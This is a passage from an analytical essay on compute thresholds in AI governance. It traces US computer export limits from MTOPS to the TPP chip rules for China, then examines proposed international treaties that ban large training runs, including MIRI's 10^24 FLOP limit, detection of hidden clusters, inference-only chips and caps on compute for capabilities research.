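The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. Vector machines did better on some scientific and military problems than their peak speed suggested. An ordinary computer therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector computer at about 0.83 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls the lower weight a rough approximation and says that officials chose 0.75 partly because China already had fast clusters made of standard parts.

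The United States proposed that limit to the other Wassenaar members in April 2005, they agreed in December, and the American rule followed the next April. A year is quick for 40 governments that decide by consensus, but they had kept using the old measure for more than five years after officials and manufacturers stopped trusting it. The parties to a compute treaty could be just as slow to replace training compute if they ever needed a better indicator.

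Two smaller numbers in the American rules lasted much longer than the main limits. One was in a provision on licence applications that referred to computers below 500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had repeatedly overlooked it while raising the main limit. The other was a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985. It applied to sales to Iran and Syria in 1994 and was still in the rules twelve years later. By then practically every computer exceeded it, so it no longer separated fast machines from slow ones and was in effect a ban on selling computers. It stayed in the rules because officials were content with a near-total restriction.

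### AI chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced AI chips sold to China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition drew on earlier experience with clusters, since training a large model means connecting thousands of chips.

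Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later did much the same with its faster H100 to make the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

On 17 October 2023 the department removed the condition about links, which brought both chips under control. It named the main measure total processing performance (TPP) and added another, performance density:

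TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density rule was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each below the limit, to get the same computing power. A chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. Further controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for moderately dense chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold.

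The H20 did far less arithmetic than the H100 but moved data to and from memory faster, which is useful for running a trained model. TPP doesn't measure memory speed. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence for it, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD the MI325X, for a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra reports.

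A rule of January 2026 put that decision into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now reviews applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a technology vendor's blog post, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and the MI325X one of 20,800, about 1 percent under the limit. Officials fitted the rule to these two chips, whose sale the president had already decided to allow, whereas Nvidia had earlier designed chips to fit existing rules.

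Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announcement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but the January change was due at least as much to a shift in policy as to technology. Chinese demand was also uncertain. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200.

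The SCALE Act, a bill from Representative John Moolenaar, would replace the fixed limit with a moving one. It would allow exports only of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of the best chips China can make domestically at scale. This resembles the moving limit the National Academies panel wanted in 1991, except that it follows China's progress instead of the world market. The limit would stay current without a new vote, but U.S. officials would have to judge what Chinese factories can produce, and Chinese companies would have reasons to mislead them.

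### Failure or maintenance

Over four decades, governments kept setting numerical limits on computers, but they changed almost every number and eventually replaced each measure. Whether the limits failed or were being maintained depends on what governments wanted them to do. Defense Department officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what they thought they could control, not on what such a computer could be used for. If the aim was to focus a small staff on the few machines that rivals could not easily get elsewhere, raising the limit was necessary maintenance. Even by that standard, the 2002 increase came too early, because servers that powerful were not yet widely available.

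The limits were a poor barrier to particular military uses. A 2001 report from the American nuclear weapons agency found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would be significantly useful to China's weapons designers. By then the limit was 85,000 MTOPS. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own needs. A weapons calculation is still dangerous when many people own computers that can do it.

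Governments could tolerate rising limits partly because export controls protect a lead. The American military was also buying faster computers, so it could stay ahead while China's machines improved. A threshold that requires the leading AI developers to report could rise for the same reason, but a threshold for a ban could not, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when someone else has a better one.

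Linking machines together, which badly weakened the MTOPS limits, would be less of a problem for a limit on training compute, because that limit covers every chip in the run. A limit on chip speed does not cap the size of a training run. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, about 5,300 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in six months, and ten times as many would reach 10^26.

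In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to use training compute itself in an export rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before most companies had to comply, so it provides little evidence of how such a limit would work.

Export limits are also easier to check at the start, because a chip has a published specification and has to cross a border. Checking on computers after export was still difficult. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that the Chinese government decided when American staff could visit exported computers, and more than 700 checks were outstanding. The visits were meant only to confirm where a computer was and what it was for. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need to know how much computation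 the chips had done, including chips that had never crossed a border.

A ban on training would also face different political pressure. From 1984 to 2002, almost every revision loosened the export limits, and exporters wanted most of those revisions. The parties to a training ban would have to keep tightening their limit. The clearest tightening of computer limits came in 2022 and 2023, when the United States restricted what another country could buy but left its own laboratories free to train models of any size.

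## International bans on large training runs

In 2025 several groups proposed treaties under which the parties would ban their own large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four named a figure. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Superintelligence here means AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), sets out a design for a "Compute Pause Button". The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

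| Proposal | Date | Ban line (FLOP) | Reporting or licensing line (FLOP) | How the number changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22: declare the run, get approval, accept monitoring | Parties can change it after the treaty takes effect; a council of the United States and China governs the treaty |
| Miotti and colleagues | April 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25: licence | No rule listed in the 2026 comparison |
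| Aguirre | 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25: licence | No rule listed in the 2026 comparison |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | 10^25 | None listed | An expert panel meets regularly and uses capability tests to set a new figure |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an example from other proposals, in which crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. But the 2026 comparison lists it as their ban threshold, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers. Al Ramiah and colleagues also give the clearest method for updating the threshold. The panel adjusts it when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. This would correct for efficiency gains, but only after someone had shown that a smaller run was enough.

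The ban thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000 and would stop development at very different points. In early 2025, a ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every known model and some larger ones. The largest runs of 2026 are probably near that figure, so the same ban would now hold training at about its present scale. MIRI's threshold is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. Nobody can determine by measurement which threshold is right, because all four are guesses about how much compute a dangerous model needs.

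Miotti would also limit processing speed to 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. A run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years at Miotti's maximum speed and 116 days at Aguirre's. These limits give other governments time to notice a forbidden run before it finishes.

### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains its reasons in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Like other supporters of compute thresholds, MIRI wants a figure that developers know before training, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Ideally, the limit would allow the most advanced models that don't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. MIRI admits that "nobody knows" how high that limit is, or how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence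 or an automated AI researcher.

MIRI doesn't think scaling laws can be used to set the training-compute threshold today, but suggests that reliable predictions might become possible if a halt stopped progress in methods and data. The parties could then set the threshold properly some years after signing the treaty.

MIRI doesn't consider existing models dangerous in the relevant sense, but thinks they may be close. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would substantially help a novice make biological or chemical weapons, and there are signs that models are speeding up AI research. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. It therefore sets the compute threshold well below today's frontier.

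It also allows for delay, since MIRI expected one or two years to pass before such a treaty took effect. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 operations would by then match one that needed between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 at the time of writing. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24, falls within that range, so a legal run might produce a model of roughly that quality as soon as the treaty took effect.

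MIRI describes the result as two gambles. One is that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 operations and methods that exist when the treaty begins. The other is that nobody can build it with 10^22 operations, the threshold for monitoring, even using methods developed illegally afterwards. People could keep using older models of any size and post-train them with up to 10^23 operations.

The argument supports a threshold well below the frontier if one accepts MIRI's view of the danger. But it gives little reason to prefer 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 or 10^25, and MIRI says it isn't committed to the exact figures.

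### Ten years at a fixed line

Even if everyone obeys a ban on training runs above a fixed compute threshold, better methods will allow more capable models to be trained below it. The table shows how much compute today's methods would need to match a training run at each threshold ten years from now. It covers a threefold yearly efficiency gain, the rate MIRI uses, and a 1.5-fold yearly gain, which might remain if research slowed.

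| Ban line (FLOP) | Value after ten years at 1.5× a year | Value after ten years at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^29 |
| 10^27 | 5.8 × 10^28 | 5.9 × 10^31 |

If training efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, it would take seventeen years for legal runs under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations to match a run of 10^27 operations today, or a little over six years if efficiency improves threefold a year. A ban at 10^27 would already allow runs of about that size, so any improvement in methods would take legal models past today's frontier.

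MIRI's treaty also depends on a limit on chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If efficiency tripled every year, a single chip could do the work of 16 after two and a half years, or after almost seven years if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI doubts is possible and considers morally undesirable.

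A ban threshold could therefore last longer than a reporting threshold if research slowed enough. At today's pace, a ban threshold would not stay useful for as long as the treaty's supporters need.

### Restricting research

Data and algorithms would keep improving under a cap, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Barnett works at MIRI and uses MIRI's treaty as the model for his analysis.

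That treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable or helps people evade monitoring, but would allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady yearly gain. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that someone might find an approach outside deep learning that needs far less compute. Either development could make the ban's compute threshold obsolete with little warning.

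Treaty parties can lower a compute threshold that turns out to be too high, but they have no way to undo the publication of a method. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which is a reason to restrict research early if governments restrict it at all.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such restrictions, five of which discourage or prevent forbidden research rather than verify anything in the usual sense. At companies that declare themselves, inspectors could review code with AI tools, interview staff and work on site permanently, as American inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers) proposes American and Chinese inspectors who could walk through the laboratories and read company messages and work logs. This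 would make it hard for a known company to hide a large research programme, but the inspectors would also see methods their own governments might want.

Secret government programmes are a harder problem, because chips and data centres are the only part of AI research with much physical presence, and research needs few of them. Scher suggests rewards for whistleblowers, citing an American securities regulator that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. He also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors a right to visit any site in a member state at short notice, though no country has ever used that right. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so a secret programme might be noticed when it recruited them.

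Gundlach and colleagues concluded that less compute could slow some research without any policing. But Scher reports a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations, for around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's treaty would not require monitoring of a cluster that size.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would drop to about 1.1-fold even at 10 percent. Progress would probably fall less, because researchers duplicate one another's work and try the best ideas first. If it follows the square root of effort, as some models of research assume, the yearly gain at 10 percent would be about 1.4-fold, or thirtyfold over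 ten years. If efficiency had been improving tenfold a year, the remaining gain would be about twofold a year, or more than a thousandfold over ten years.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. If they do, a ban that removed most human researchers might slow progress much less than these figures imply, because small models that run on home hardware are easy to copy and hard to find.

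### Finding hidden training

MIRI illustrates detection with the largest cluster that its treaty would leave unmonitored. An H100 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 730 days

At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the run would take a sixteen-chip cluster five years. MIRI says that even two years would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might notice the run. It also admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find a cluster that small. At full speed, the cluster would take a week to pass 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin.

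A government that wanted to cheat would use more chips. The next table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each ban line within a year at 40 percent of full speed, and the signs that Koopmanschap and Barten associate with sites of about that size.

| Ban line (FLOP) | H100s needed | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
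| 10^25 | 800 | A building with chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10^27 | 80,000 | A site drawing about 80 megawatts, with a very large cooling plant |

A low threshold is much harder to enforce. In the satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed every one below that. This is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide the sites it tested. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Spreading training over many sites makes detection even harder.

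Sales records could also help investigators find chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. So few companies make these chips that governments could track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then only have to find chips that were already hidden when the treaty began.

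Known chips could still undermine a treaty by shortening the time a country needs to catch up in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other, in which computing capacity doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need a year of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. Two years later, it would have sixteen times as much computing capacity and would need less than six months. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating.

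After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan presents these figures as an illustration based on assumed values. The mechanism is plausible without those values, because if a treaty caps training runs but lets the parties keep installing chips, each side can break out faster every year, even if the cap was well chosen and nobody has yet cheated.

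The parties would also want a way to leave. Finke found no specific criteria for ending the whole agreement in the older treaties he reviewed, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. For an AI treaty, Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organization works out when development can safely resume, plus a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members would have time to react to an outsider that was catching up. That notice is short compared with other treaties and would give the remaining members little time to prepare after a rival announced it was leaving.

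### Too low or too high

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s limit of 10^24 operations would forbid a great deal of harmless work. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars, and models trained with far more compute have been freely available for years without causing a catastrophe. A reader of MIRI's post observed that the limit is a tenth of Europe's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's, so politicians may not take it seriously. The reader thought legislators had chosen their figures for political feasibility, and MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis.

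MIRI also responds that people would lose less than one might infer from the number. They could still use every model that exists when the treaty begins, and the parties could make exceptions for things like medical technology and safety testing. This protects today's benefits but does little to preserve those that would have come from more capable general models, and MIRI accepts that people would give up some of these under the treaty.

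A ban at 10^27, by contrast, would allow a run more than 200 times the size of R1's, and would not prevent dangerous skills that need less compute than the limit. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals partly address this by requiring a licence from 10^25, so a regulator could examine a model and refuse permission well below the ban. Efficient models that need less than 10^25 would escape the licence too. But a high limit is less burdensome to obey and easier to verify by satellite, and governments are more likely to sign it.

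*AI breakout time* gives a different argument for a low compute limit. AI models already help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model should take less time than the fifth before it. A higher limit lets a violator start closer to a dangerous model, leaving others less time to intervene.

Another reader of MIRI's post argued that enforcement should come first. If superintelligence needed only 10^20 operations, about 27 hours on a single H100, no government could enforce a limit that low, and the reader thought a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one. This is a good objection to lowering the limit indefinitely, but it doesn't show that a limit of 10^27 is safe.

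The critics are right that no known threshold is protective without being a heavy burden. If a threshold is too low, the parties can see what they are missing and raise it, but they may discover that it is too high only after someone has trained a dangerous model. Whether this advantage of a low threshold justifies its burden depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues want governments to act on a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and concede that the political will does not yet exist.

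### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would limit chips instead of training runs. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and switch to making "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. One version builds an approved model's parameters permanently into the chip. As the new chips became available, the parties would phase out the older ones.

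Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, all Berkeley professors and members of the group, claim that a pause in AI development could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Mint carried their opinion article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, in English. They base their claim on how narrow the chip supply chain is. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German firm for the machines' mirrors.

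MIRI considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. As a compromise, its own treaty allows both so that people can go on using AI. The hardwired pause would preserve most of that use and still make training slow to resume. In Gan's terms, the parties could keep adding computing capacity without shortening the time needed to break out, provided that the new chips really couldn't train.

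A rule about chips would also avoid the need to specify how many operations are dangerous. But it would have to define a chip that can't practically be used for training, and manufacturers can quickly design products to fit just inside a definition, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20. A chip with one model built into it is easier to define than one that is just bad at training, though it would give the model's owner considerable market power, which Eichengreen and colleagues say regulators would have to control.

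Older chips are the main weakness of such a ban. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, and argues that a project of that size would be hard to hide. If efficiency tripled every year, a similar model would need about 400 of those chips after five years and two after ten. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, it would still need about 1,700 after ten years. A decade-long pause therefore needs either slower research or a nearly complete count of the old chips. Fithian says the tools for checking what those chips are doing are still in development.

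Inference-only chips would also allow some progress. People could run approved models for longer on each problem and use those models' answers to train a small model on hidden older chips. The pause would limit new frontier models much more effectively than it would limit what people can do with existing ones.

### Limits on the share of compute

Other proposals would limit the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for advancing capabilities. Requiring 100 percent for customers would amount to a pause. The proposals are for American law, but AI Futures Project says they are also promising for an international agreement.

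*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to check such a limit. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips, with its owner and purpose, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. They would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent.

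A limit on compute for capabilities research would slow both training runs and the search for more efficient methods, which is the main cause of erosion in treaty limits. Setting it doesn't require knowing how much compute a dangerous model needs. But it does require a definition of capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define crisply. Companies also learn how to build better models from many safety experiments. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, the error would be larger than the allowance for capabilities research in the AI Futures Project's example.

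Capping the share of compute used for capabilities research also restricts that research less as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI reported for compute capacity in 2026, a cut from 66 to 20 percent would return capabilities research to its original amount of compute in about fifteen months. With a cut to 5 percent, this would take about two years and eight months. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares as regulators measured models' capabilities, so this limit would need frequent revision too.

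According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so American laboratories that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground to Chinese ones than many people expect. If so, the limit is easier to accept, but a large cut in research compute also causes a smaller delay. A company could undo the cut in a day by giving the chips back to its researchers, but a country that had replaced its training chips would first have to build new ones.
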